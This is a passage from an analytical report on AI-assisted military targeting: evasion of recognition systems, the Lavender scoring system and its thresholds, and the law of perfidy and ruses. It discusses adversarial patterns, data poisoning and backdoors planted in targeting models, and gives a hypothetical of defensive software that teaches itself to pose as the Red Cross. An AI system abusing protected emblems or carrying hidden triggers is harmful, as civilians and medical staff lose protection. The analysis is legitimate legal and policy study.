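Everyone whose score lies between *t* and *t* + *B*/*c* will therefore lower it below the threshold. If the Jury, which sets the threshold, foresees this, it will lower the threshold by *B*/*c* so that the people it wanted to flag can no longer evade. So the model predicts that the target signature will broaden even before anyone has tried to evade.

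In the earlier example of ten people on a road, lowering the threshold to 0.4 made the system report the soldier who had covered his rifle, but also the civilian who scored 0.52. If that civilian makes himself look less like a soldier too, he can bring his score below 0.4, and the system no longer reports him. So the lower threshold causes extra false positives only if civilians don't adapt, but adapting is a burden on them.

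Much therefore depends on whether civilians can adapt. *Strategic Classification* assumes that people know about the classifier, as university applicants might know that test scores count. A civilian in a war zone may not know that a classifier exists, let alone which habits raise his score. Fighters have more reason to find out and an organisation to tell them. Bombing can also raise civilians' scores by forcing them to move house or borrow a phone.

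For one natural class of cost functions, *Strategic Classification* gives designers efficient ways to plan for evasion that come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error. For cost functions in general, finding even a roughly optimal rule is computationally intractable. The model also assumes that everybody wants the same label. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) drops that assumption, so it can cover people who want the system to pick them out, such as the crew of a decoy. These papers were written with spam filters, schools and employers in mind, so they are evidence about incentives and not about what armies do.

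### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

The best-known broad signatures in recent warfare had little to do with AI. From 2008, the CIA carried out "signature strikes", mainly in the tribal areas of Pakistan, on people whose names it did not know. Analysts watched drone video for behaviour they associated with militants, such as armed men travelling in a convoy or gathering at a suspicious compound. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the US government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. This made it hard for the government to learn how broad its signatures were, because most people killed by mistake would be counted as combatants.

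In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them, and that the strike had not targeted any particular individual. Even if analysts accurately read the behaviour of the people outside, they could not see who was held in the compound.

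The fighters in Pakistan wore no uniforms and lived among civilians, which is one reason the CIA did not have their names. In that loose sense, concealment contributed to signature strikes. But not knowing who was who would have been reason enough to target people by their behaviour, and there is no good evidence that the CIA began doing so because its targets had found new ways to hide. Evidence of deliberate evasion comes later. In 2013 Associated Press reporters found an al-Qaeda document in Timbuktu, Mali, with 22 tips for avoiding drones, such as hiding under thick trees. It dated from 2011, three years after the signature strikes began, so the evasion may well have been a response to them.

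Place and movement can also decide an attack when software is involved. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, reports that the Pentagon's Maven software detected a vehicle that the Americans watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm.

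The men were not hiding, and Maven seems to have correctly detected a vehicle. Shabibi does not explain why the commander judged it hostile, but the most likely reason is that it was near the raid. Many civilians would match a signature such as "a vehicle near the raid", and a better detector would find more of them. Signatures based on social ties have the same problem. In Airwars' fictional strike, Christo's risk score rises because about 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, which could also be true of a civilian such as a barber in a garrison town.

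### Areas where anything that moves is a target

Drones have made a strip along both sides of the front in Ukraine so dangerous that soldiers call it the kill zone. Drone crews there often treat any movement as hostile, which is about as broad as a target signature can be. Evasion gives them some reason to do so. Russian infantry move singly or in pairs under thermal capes, as the Ukrainian commander near Dobropillia described, and a crew that can make out only a faint warm shape has little to go on except its movement.

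Two other explanations fit at least as well. Drones have become cheap enough to use against a single man on foot, and most civilians have left. Suppose 990 soldiers and 10 civilians remain in one part of the zone. A rule that flags everyone who moves is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the broad signature in the invented town. Crews could adopt such a rule even if no one were evading them, because it would seldom look wrong to them.

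This rule flags every civilian who goes outside, while the broad signature in the town flagged one civilian in ten. Those who stay are often old, ill or poor, and have to go out for water or food. A high share of correct flags therefore doesn't protect individual civilians, and an army that reports only that share leaves out the risk to them.

In Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the river from Russian positions, Russian drones have hunted people on foot, on bicycles and in cars. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that the attacks on civilians were deliberate and amounted to crimes against humanity. The operators had live video of the people they attacked. If the commission is right, neither evasion nor poor recognition explains the attacks.

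### How Lavender scored people

The most detailed public evidence about a loosened target signature concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rates how likely each person in Gaza is to be a militant. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.

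Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published an analysis of the system in June 2026. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German outlet netzpolitik.org, Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, which suits an army that can name some of its enemies but has no list of confirmed civilians. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and a large group of people about whom they know nothing for certain. The software looks for what the confirmed militants have in common and scores everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble them. Someone then sets a threshold score.

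An Israeli officer publicly described much the same design before the war, in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. "Colonel Yoav", who led the data science and AI centre of the intelligence Unit 8200, said his team ranked people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham's investigation, the full text of which is also in the AI Incident Database, quotes footage of the lecture.

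The breadth of a target signature then depends on the examples of militants from which the software learns. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He did not consider either group militants. Their calls and contacts resemble those of other public employees, so the software became more likely to mark them as militants too. The labels broadened the signature before anyone had set a threshold, and a later check of the scores would not easily reveal this.

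### What 90 percent accuracy meant

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised wide use of the system. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were not affiliated. That would still be a false positive rate of under 0.2 percent across Gaza's 2.3 million people.

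A sample of several hundred is large enough for this purpose, since with 300 people chance alone would seldom move the result by more than three or four points. The definition is a bigger problem. "Affiliated with Hamas" could include a ministry clerk, whom the law would normally treat as a civilian, and a reviewer using that definition would have counted him as correctly identified. The sample also covered only people whom Lavender had marked, so it could not show how many fighters the system missed.

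An accuracy figure applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, and lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less. In a hypothetical example, an army first marks 20,000 people as militants with 90 percent accuracy, so 2,000 are wrongly marked. It then lowers the threshold and marks another 17,000, of whom only 60 percent are militants. Accuracy across all 37,000 falls to 76 percent, and the number of people wrongly marked rises to 8,800. An officer who still assumed 90 percent accuracy would expect 3,700 errors, less than half the actual number.

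### Why the threshold moved

One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and recalled superiors shouting for more. He said the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers as targets. His testimony directly supports the later steps of the argument, in which a lower threshold leads to the targeting of people with civilian jobs.

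This case is no evidence that evasion leads to broader target signatures, because the motive B. described was demand for targets. In previous wars the army had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, and officers could examine each case. After 7 October 2023 it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, regardless of rank. B. said the army did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. The officers needed tens of thousands of names quickly, and nobody in these accounts says the fighters had become harder to recognise.

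Other reporting supports this. The Washington Post investigation found that the army began with a "target bank" built up over years, which then ran low. To refill it, the army turned to the Gospel, a system that mainly proposes buildings. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account in Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. The article is a polemic against the war, and the exchange concerns air strikes in general, not Lavender, but it points to the same pressure as B.'s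 testimony.

The army also relaxed its human checks. Two people told The Washington Post that an analyst had originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked without any corroboration. B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was a man. In the invented town, if half of the 90 civilians were women, that check would remove 45 civilians and leave 45, since it can't distinguish a male civilian from a fighter.

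Better checks would have been slow but feasible. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 200 hours. At five hours each, they take 185,000 hours, or about eleven weeks of eight-hour days for all 300 soldiers if they did nothing else. The army could have kept its old standard by attacking fewer people per week. One officer who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that it wasn't worth using manpower on a junior militant.

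### The army's denial

In its 2024 response to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

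The argument resumed in September 2026 with a documentary that, according to *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. The army replied on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army said, among other points, that AI has never independently selected targets and that Lavender is a database that assists analysts. The army also objected that the interviewees mostly knew only the early, intelligence stages of a process that continues with operational planning and approval.

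That objection is somewhat persuasive when an intelligence officer describes how commanders approved a strike. It is less persuasive about thresholds, because people are scored at the intelligence stage, where these officers worked. The army's claim that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist is also hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture, unless the army stopped using such a system or draws a fine distinction between predicting and ranking. The army did not address in either statement whether anyone had lowered a threshold.

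The accusers' evidence also has limits. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, considers the reporting on Lavender highly limited and difficult to verify. The witnesses are anonymous, and the film is not independent of the 2024 investigation, since Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the interviews. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people and confirmed the scoring and the weakened checks, though some of them may also have talked to Abraham. The claim that the threshold moved rests mainly on B, who says he used the system. His account is plausible, but no published log or directive confirms it.

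### When evasion itself raises the score

Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, wrote a book under a pen name in 2021 about how to build a "target machine". His examples of features that can raise a person's rating include changing mobile phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. People familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that frequent changes of address and phone number could raise a person's score in that system. Fighters make such changes to avoid being tracked, so a person's attempt to hide can count as evidence against them.

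Frequent changes of address or phone may be a reasonable feature outside a war. Few people move house every few months, and those who do are perhaps a little more likely to have something to hide. Once the bombing began, hundreds of thousands of people in Gaza left their homes, many of them several times. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of Abraham's sources said, and he described people who lost their phones or gave them to a friend or a wife. A feature that matched few people in 2021 matched many by late 2023, without any change to the software, because civilians had changed their behaviour.

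How much this mattered depends on how much weight the software gave these features and whether the army adjusted them after the displacement began, neither of which is public. Sariel's book appeared before the war, so the army did not add these features in response to anything Hamas did after 7 October. But a signature can broaden without anyone deciding to broaden it, so an army that never changed its threshold might not notice. The fabric over the buried rockets exposed Hamas because few other people used it, whereas a new phone number reveals very little in a place where almost everyone has had to flee.

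## Which disguises the law allows, and who answers for the harm they cause

Most of the evasion described so far is lawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse may mislead the enemy or tempt him into recklessness, as long as it breaks no other rule and doesn't exploit the enemy's respect for legal protections. Lawful ruses include thermal capes, striped trucks, decoy drones and printed patterns that make a person detector overlook the soldier wearing them.

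The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a worked legal example from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, sets out four conditions:

1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of war gives.
2. It invites the enemy to trust in that protection.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that trust.
4. An enemy dies, suffers injury or falls into captivity as a result.

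The examples in Article 37 are pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a white flag, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state. A soldier who raises his hands and then shoots the men who come to capture him meets all four conditions. If he raises his hands, waits until they lower their rifles and then runs away, he has abused their trust but hurt nobody, so he has not broken the rule.

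States disagree about the fourth condition. The United States does not accept that capture counts under customary law, but the ICRC thinks it does. Lawyers also disagree about failed attempts. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty extends the ban to them, although Article 37 does not mention them.

Price (2020), an article by a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives two reasons for the prohibition. Enemies need some way to talk to each other, or a war could end only when one side destroyed the other. Soldiers will also spare civilians and the wounded more readily if the law forbids the enemy to use that restraint to kill the soldiers who show it.

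### Emblems and uniforms

The rules on emblems are stricter because they can be broken without anyone being harmed. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and red crescent, the white flag and the emblem of cultural property, and any use of the UN emblem without permission. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks the law even if the enemy never sees the truck.

Article 39 bans any use of a neutral state's flags or uniforms in the conflict. It also bans using the enemy's uniform while attacking, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. Some lawyers read the customary rule more narrowly, as covering only use during an attack. An army may still use the enemy's passwords. Price explains that armies can guard and change their passwords, but a uniform or an emblem is useless if its owner has to hide it or keep changing it.

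### When fighters must look like fighters

The 1907 Hague Regulations, reproduced in OpenCasebook's *Concept of Combatancy*, required militias to have a responsible commander, wear a fixed emblem recognisable at a distance, carry their weapons openly and obey the laws of war. Guerrillas could seldom survive while wearing an emblem, so Article 44(3) of the 1977 Protocol relaxed these conditions.

Its general rule is that combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack or a military operation in preparation for one. Where the nature of the hostilities makes this impossible, an armed fighter keeps his status as a combatant if he carries his weapons openly during each engagement and while he is visible to the enemy during the deployment before an attack in which he is to take part. If he does so, his civilian clothes do not count as perfidy. If he fails to carry his weapons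 openly at these times, he loses prisoner-of-war status on capture and his captors may try him, but they must give him protections equivalent to those of a prisoner of war.

The United States gave this exception as one of its main reasons for refusing to ratify the Protocol, because it thought irregular fighters would use it to hide among civilians. Britain ratified on the understanding that the exception applies only in occupied territory and in wars of national liberation. Under Article 44(7), the exception is not meant to change the normal practice of regular troops wearing uniforms.

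Drones make the word "visible" more important. The Protocol does not say whether a fighter is visible to the enemy when only a camera two kilometres away can see him. If he is, a guerrilla in civilian clothes must show his rifle for much longer than the drafters probably imagined, and the rifle is what a recognition system is built to detect. A uniformed soldier who throws a coat over his rifle is using camouflage, provided the coat doesn't make him look like a civilian, but a guerrilla in a farmer's clothes who does the same on his way to an attack falls outside the exception, because it depends on his carrying the rifle openly.

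*The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023), an American law article, treats the ban on perfidy as part of the same system because the threat of punishment gives fighters a reason to distinguish themselves from civilians. That reason is weak for a soldier who expects a drone to kill him long before a court could try him.

### Sorting the hard cases

For most disguises, the answer depends on what the wearer does next.

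| Disguise | Wearer only hides | Wearer uses it to kill or injure |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage or thermal cape | Lawful | Lawful |
| Pattern that stops software detecting the wearer | Lawful | Lawful |
| Civilian clothes | Usually lawful, with a risk to the wearer's status on capture | Perfidy, unless the Article 44(3) exception applies |
| Pattern that only software reads as "civilian" | Probably lawful | Disputed |
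| Visible red cross | Unlawful | Unlawful, and also perfidy |
| Pattern that only software reads as a red cross | Disputed | Disputed |
| Pretended surrender | Not prohibited perfidy, but unlawful if it involves a white flag | Perfidy |

The Protocol's drafters chose to place civilian clothes between the disguises the law allows and those it forbids. The ICRC's draft of Article 37 listed disguising combatants in civilian clothing as an example of perfidy. According to Price, the drafters replaced this example with feigning civilian status because captors might have used the original wording to punish fighters entitled to be prisoners of war.

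A Russian artillery chief described Ukrainian soldiers who rode bicycles disguised as civilians. Whether they committed perfidy depends largely on the sequence of events. If they only fetched supplies, they were hiding, and nobody died because of the disguise. By his account, some took out weapons after his guns had fired, but that was not clearly perfidy either, because the Russians had already stopped trusting the disguise. A soldier would clearly commit perfidy if he cycled up to a Russian position, relied on the soldiers there to spare him as a civilian, and shot them.

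A lawful disguise of this kind, if used repeatedly, may harm civilians more than an unlawful one used once. The law of perfidy prohibits only deceptions that end in death, injury or capture, but an artillery crew that has seen ten soldiers on bicycles may stop assuming that any cyclist is a civilian.

### The raid on the Jenin hospital

On 30 January 2024, about a dozen members of the Israeli forces entered the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank. Security cameras filmed them in the corridors with rifles, some dressed as medical staff and others as civilians, including as women in headscarves. One carried a folded wheelchair. They killed three men, Mohammed Jalamneh and the brothers Mohammed and Basel Ghazawi.

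Israel said Jalamneh was planning an imminent attack and the men were hiding in the hospital, and Palestinian armed groups claimed the dead as members. The hospital said the men were asleep and Basel Ghazawi was a patient paralysed by a spinal injury. In February 2024, UN-appointed human rights experts said the killings might amount to war crimes and the disguises were, on their face, perfidy.

Israel never signed the Protocol, so the case against it rests on customary law. The dispute over capture does not help Israel, because the men died. But their deaths meet the fourth condition only if they resulted from betraying an enemy's trust. The people deceived were nurses, visitors and guards, and if the hospital's account is right, the three men never saw the disguises.

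According to Price, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an international expert study of cyber warfare, accepts that the deceived person and the victim can be different people. But in its example, the deceived person belongs to the enemy's forces. CCDCOE describes a fictional case in which an army sends civilians a false message through a Red Cross app, and concludes that this does not invite the confidence of an "adversary". On that reading, tricking the nurses would not be enough, and the prosecution would have to show that the men, or lookouts working for them, let the raiders approach because the raiders looked like doctors and patients.

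The older Hague rule against killing "treacherously" does not mention confidence, and it fits the Jenin facts better. Israel could reply that the raid was a police operation, in which plain clothes are normal. But police may shoot to kill only as a last resort to protect life, which would be hard to reconcile with killing men in their sleep. If Basel Ghazawi could not defend himself, he was out of the fight whatever the raiders wore.

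No report suggests that recognition software was used. The raid is relevant because the raiders used disguise to attack, whereas most of the disguises in this report are meant to avoid attack. People in Jenin now have a reason to doubt that a man in a white coat is a medical worker, as the soldiers in Shejaiya doubted the white cloth that the escaped hostages carried.

### Can a machine be deceived?

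Perfidy means leading an enemy "to believe" something, and it is unclear whether fooling a machine counts. The Tallinn experts split over a case in which hackers kill an enemy through his pacemaker, using malware that the device accepts as a genuine update from a civilian manufacturer. Most thought this was perfidy, but a minority thought that only a human being can have the confidence that perfidy betrays.

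Price defends the minority view, arguing that a pacemaker accepts an update because certain conditions in its code are met, not because it believes anyone is legally protected. The treaty's reference to killing, injuring or capturing an adversary makes sense only if the adversary is a person. The official elements of the crime at the International Criminal Court also refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price adds that armies should guard their own systems, as they guard their passwords, rather than expect the law to do it for them.

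He admits that his view has an awkward result. The killing is perfidy if the pacemaker's owner has to tap a button to accept the update, because a person has been fooled, but not if the device accepts the update by itself. He answers that the rule punishes the abuse of trust between people, not the death of a combatant, whom the enemy may kill anyway.

Kwik took much the same position in 2024. He preferred to say that machines "are just executing their programming" rather than treat a recognition system as an extension of its user's will, which would mean that whoever fools the system fools the user. But he thought perfidy was easier to establish when an operator cancels a strike because the software has wrongly identified the target as a protected person.

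Suppose Kwik's soldiers in sunglasses, whom software classifies as Red Cross staff, walk up to an enemy position and kill its crew. The soldiers committed perfidy if a decision-support system there showed an officer the words "Red Cross" and the officer held fire, but not if an autonomous gun held fire by itself, even though the glasses, the plan and the deaths are the same.

Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, agreed that AI lacks the subjective reliance that perfidy requires. She noted a growing debate about whether the law should treat a system's functional decisions as a kind of belief.

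By June 2026 both she and Kwik had taken the opposite view. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that sends out humanitarian transponder codes. The enemy's software classifies it as medical and withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy launches attack drones that kill people. They call this perfidy and say the law does not require that a human be deceived. Their test is whether the signal led the enemy to act as its duty to protect requires, and they treat a machine that stands in for human decisions as an extension of those decisions.

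Their best argument concerns incentives. The more reliably an army's systems spare anything that looks medical, the easier they are to exploit. If the law permits that exploitation, armies have a reason to make their systems ignore signs of protection. Price had already written in 2020 that armies might stop using such systems or relax the standards for distinction in their programming. Relaxing those standards would be another way to broaden the target signature, and it would put medical staff and civilians at risk.

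The incentive argument is a good reason to prohibit the conduct, but Price's textual points still hold, especially in criminal trials, where courts should not stretch a definition against the accused. No court has ruled on the question, but a reasonable compromise would be to hold a state responsible for the sunglasses attack on the autonomous gun without assuming that the International Criminal Court could convict the soldiers.

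### A red cross that only software can see

The emblem rules might avoid the problem, since a breach doesn't require deceiving an enemy. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, discuss these rules in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). They consider software that defends a military network and learns on its own that posing as the ICRC reduces attacks. They conclude that misuse of the emblem is a breach whether it fools a person or a machine, and whether or not the operators foresaw it. They think posing as a civilian network purely for defence is closer to camouflage.

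The White convoy may break another rule. Article 18 of the Protocol (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*) reserves certain distinctive signals for medical units and transports and forbids any other use of them. If the convoy's codes are among those signals, sending them is already unlawful before any drone takes off.

These rules work less well for a pattern with no red cross visible to a person, because a patch of coloured noise that a model classifies as "medical" is hard to describe as use of an emblem. Price suggested extending the rule to images intended to appear to a machine as an emblem, which implies that he thought the present rule did not cover them.

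Intent is also harder to prove here than with a painted cross. Soldiers seldom know what label the enemy's software gives them, and Kwik points out in the 2024 Lieber Institute post that they may know only that the glasses work. Someone who designed a pattern to produce the label "Red Cross" clearly meant to abuse the protection, but someone who tried patterns on a captured drone until it stopped reacting may have produced the same label without knowing it.

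### When the evading party becomes the attacker

Deceiving a machine can also turn its weapons on other people. Most duties of precaution and the ban on attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians apply to whoever carries out an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Placing a deceptive sticker is not in itself violent, and lawyers had the same difficulty with computer code. Many now ask whether an operation can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Kwik applies this test to deceptions aimed at AI and distinguishes five strategies by what the evading party wants.

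| Strategy | What the evading party wants | Is it an attack by the evading party? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system fires on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The system fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The system fires at anything except the evading party | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | The system misses the evading party's people or equipment | Normally no |
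| Random drop | The system becomes less accurate in general | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

With a military false positive, the evading party is lawfully attacking enemy forces with the enemy's own weapon, but it must take the same care as if the weapon were its own. If villagers live beside the enemy tank it wants destroyed, it must weigh their likely deaths against the value of the tank. Kwik suggests triggering the deception only when few civilians are near.

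Kwik's historical example of the agnostic strategy is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German bombers to hit civilian districts by mistake. Presumably the British wanted to save the real targets and did not want the houses destroyed. Kwik thinks a deceiver's indifference about who gets hurt doesn't matter if the harm is foreseeable.

A false negative makes a weapon less violent, so he normally doesn't count causing one as an attack. Some lawyers would count anything that seriously impairs the enemy's military capacity, including a cyber operation that disables air defences. The classification makes little practical difference, because hiding a soldier from a sensor rarely puts a civilian in the line of fire.

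Time and control affect what the evading party can foresee. Poisoning means tampering with the data from which a model learns. It might make a model more ready to fire, but if the enemy will deploy that model next month in a place it has not yet chosen, Kwik thinks the harm is too remote for the poisoning to be an attack. He considers a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, the kind of deception most likely to count as an attack, because the evading party can set it off and so control when and where the system goes wrong.

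The framework is hardest to apply when a person makes the final decision. The 2024 Lieber Institute post discusses how far an evading party is responsible for deaths when the corrupted software only advised an operator, who then chose to fire. Kwik suggests considering whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the advice, and whether the evading party could foresee that the operator would follow it. An operator with 20 seconds per target is more likely to accept bad advice than one with an hour, so a deployer that carelessly rushes its operators might make the evading party's responsibility easier to establish.

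### The bags at the market

Kwik's article includes another version of the turtle story, in which the evading party hands out patterned bags at a market and an automatic gun shoots the villagers who carry them home.

If the evading party wanted this, perhaps to turn the village against the army that owns the gun, the strategy is a civilian false positive. Handing out the bags is then itself an attack on civilians, which Article 51(2) forbids, and those responsible may be guilty of a war crime. The villagers remain civilians. Carrying a bag is not taking part in hostilities, and most of them couldn't know what the pattern did.

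The evading party might instead say that it only wanted the gun to waste ammunition while its soldiers crossed a field, and had nothing against the villagers. Kwik would call this an agnostic false positive. The harm is foreseeable at a busy market, so the evading party is still the attacker and has all of an attacker's duties. It could hardly fulfil them, because there is no military target where the gun will fire.

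If the evading party nails the same bags to fence posts in an empty field, the gun shoots at the posts. Nobody has reason to expect injuries, and the bags are ordinary decoys.

Kwik's test of foreseeable harm gives sensible answers in all three versions. It would also apply to an evading party that claims not to have thought about the consequences, if a reasonable person in its place would have thought about them.

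### Intent, foresight and the parry

The Oslo Manual (2020), a study by another group of experts, deals with hackers who interfere with an enemy weapon without taking full control of it. The hacker is responsible for the consequences if he knowingly directs the weapon at a target or category of targets he has chosen, or intends it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If he only foresees that the enemy's attacks will become indiscriminate, the Manual says he has probably broken other duties under Articles 57(1) and 58(c). On Kwik's reading, the enemy is then still the attacker. If two sides fight over control of a weapon and it crashes into civilians, the Manual says it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

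William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, uses "parry" to mean redirecting violence away from its intended object. Someone who parries is not taking over the weapon to use it as his own, so he does not become the attacker unless he effectively decides what the weapon will hit.

The three approaches lead to the same result more often than their wording suggests. A party that hands someone a bag at the market is deciding who gets shot, so it has probably chosen a category of targets even if it claims indifference. A better test of whether the approaches differ is a deception that doesn't direct fire at anyone in particular, such as a banner that makes the gun fire erratically.

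| Case | Kwik | Oslo Manual | Boothby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags handed out to get villagers shot | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Bags handed out to draw fire away from soldiers | Attacker | Probably attacker | Probably attacker |
| Banner that makes the gun fire erratically beside the village, with no wish to hurt anyone | Attacker if harm is foreseeable | Not attacker, but probably in breach of other duties | Parry, so not attacker |
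| The same banner in empty country | Not attacker | Not attacker | Not attacker |

In the case of the banner beside the village, whoever counts as the attacker must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain. Kwik gives that status to the evading party because the deployer often cannot see the deception. A pattern may be invisible to people, and even a careful army may learn of it only when its gun starts shooting. If the deployer is the only attacker, nobody who knows about the danger has a duty to do this weighing.

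Foreseeability, however, seems too broad a test when applied to other defences. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), a response to Kwik's research, Boothby mentions the electronic warfare that makes incoming missiles miss their targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If a city's defenders jam a missile, it will foreseeably come down somewhere, perhaps on a block of flats, but it would be strange to say that the defenders attacked their own neighbours. Boothby finds it hard to describe mere deflection as an attack, because the violent act is still that of the state that fired the missile. He accepts that there is a strong case for calling a party the attacker if it takes complete control of a weapon and then uses it to cause harm, and he expects many difficult cases in between.

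Kwik says that smokescreens and lasers that blind a drone's camera are normally not attacks. He can distinguish them from adversarial patterns because the deployer knows about jamming and smoke and can plan for them. This suggests narrowing his rule, so that the evading party becomes the attacker only when it foresees the harm and the deployer could not reasonably have foreseen it. The state that launched the jammed missile would then still answer for the harm it caused, but the party that hung the banner would answer for the harm that resulted from it.

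Any test based on knowledge or intent also depends on the available evidence, and soldiers can take the banner down before anyone investigates. Kwik would infer the intent from the technique, because a backdoor that activates at a chosen moment can hardly be an accident. The deployer usually holds the records that would show what its system detected, and it has its own reasons to blame the enemy. Neither Kwik's framework nor the Oslo Manual binds any state. Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik* lists him among the drafters of a new manual on the international law of AI in warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027.

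### The evading party's duties to civilians

A party that is not the attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians, because Article 57(1) covers all military operations, including hanging up a banner to deceive an AI system. As Kwik puts it, a party may not use a deception if it is blatantly obvious that the system will go on a rampage in a crowded street. The deceiving party does not have to weigh civilian deaths against its military advantage, though, because that rule applies only to attacks.

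Article 58 requires each party, as far as feasible, to try to move its own population and other civilians under its control away from military objectives, to avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. These duties can limit disguises that the rules on perfidy do not prohibit. An army that carries ammunition in ordinary delivery vans may not be committing perfidy, but it brings a military target into civilian traffic. Whether it has breached Article 58 depends on what else it could feasibly have done, such as using a separate road or driving at night.

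Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movement of civilians to shield military objectives, and Article 12 forbids using medical units in this way. Soldiers are using human shields if they walk among refugees so that a system will count too many civilians and hold its fire.

Kwik asks whether it is still human shielding if the civilians don't exist, as when a pattern on the roof of an arms depot makes a surveillance system report dozens of people there. His first instinct is that it is not, since it puts nobody in danger. He compares it with a false rumour that families are living next to the depot, though he accepts that both sides have reasonable arguments. The best argument against him is that an enemy fooled by an imaginary crowd may disbelieve a real one. Article 51(7) is a poor fit for that harm, because it refers to the presence of civilians, and none were present.

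Under Article 51(8), one side's violations of these rules do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. An army whose enemy hides behind human shields may not launch an attack that would kill too many of them and then blame the enemy for the excess deaths. Similarly, an army that has lost soldiers to attackers in civilian clothes may not start treating civilian clothes as a sign that the wearer is an enemy fighter.

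The rule applies to the bags as well. The party that handed them out is the attacker, but the army that owns the gun must still monitor it and stop it if it starts shooting villagers. Kwik limits this duty to deceptions that the army could foresee and identify. If the army could have noticed the deception after the first shot but let the gun keep firing, both sides would be responsible for the later deaths.

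## The duty to distinguish when appearance can be faked

Article 48 requires an army to tell lawful targets from civilians and civilian objects at all times, even when the enemy is disguised. Under Article 50(3), a population does not lose its civilian character because some fighters live in it, so an army can't treat a whole village as hostile because guerrillas sleep there.

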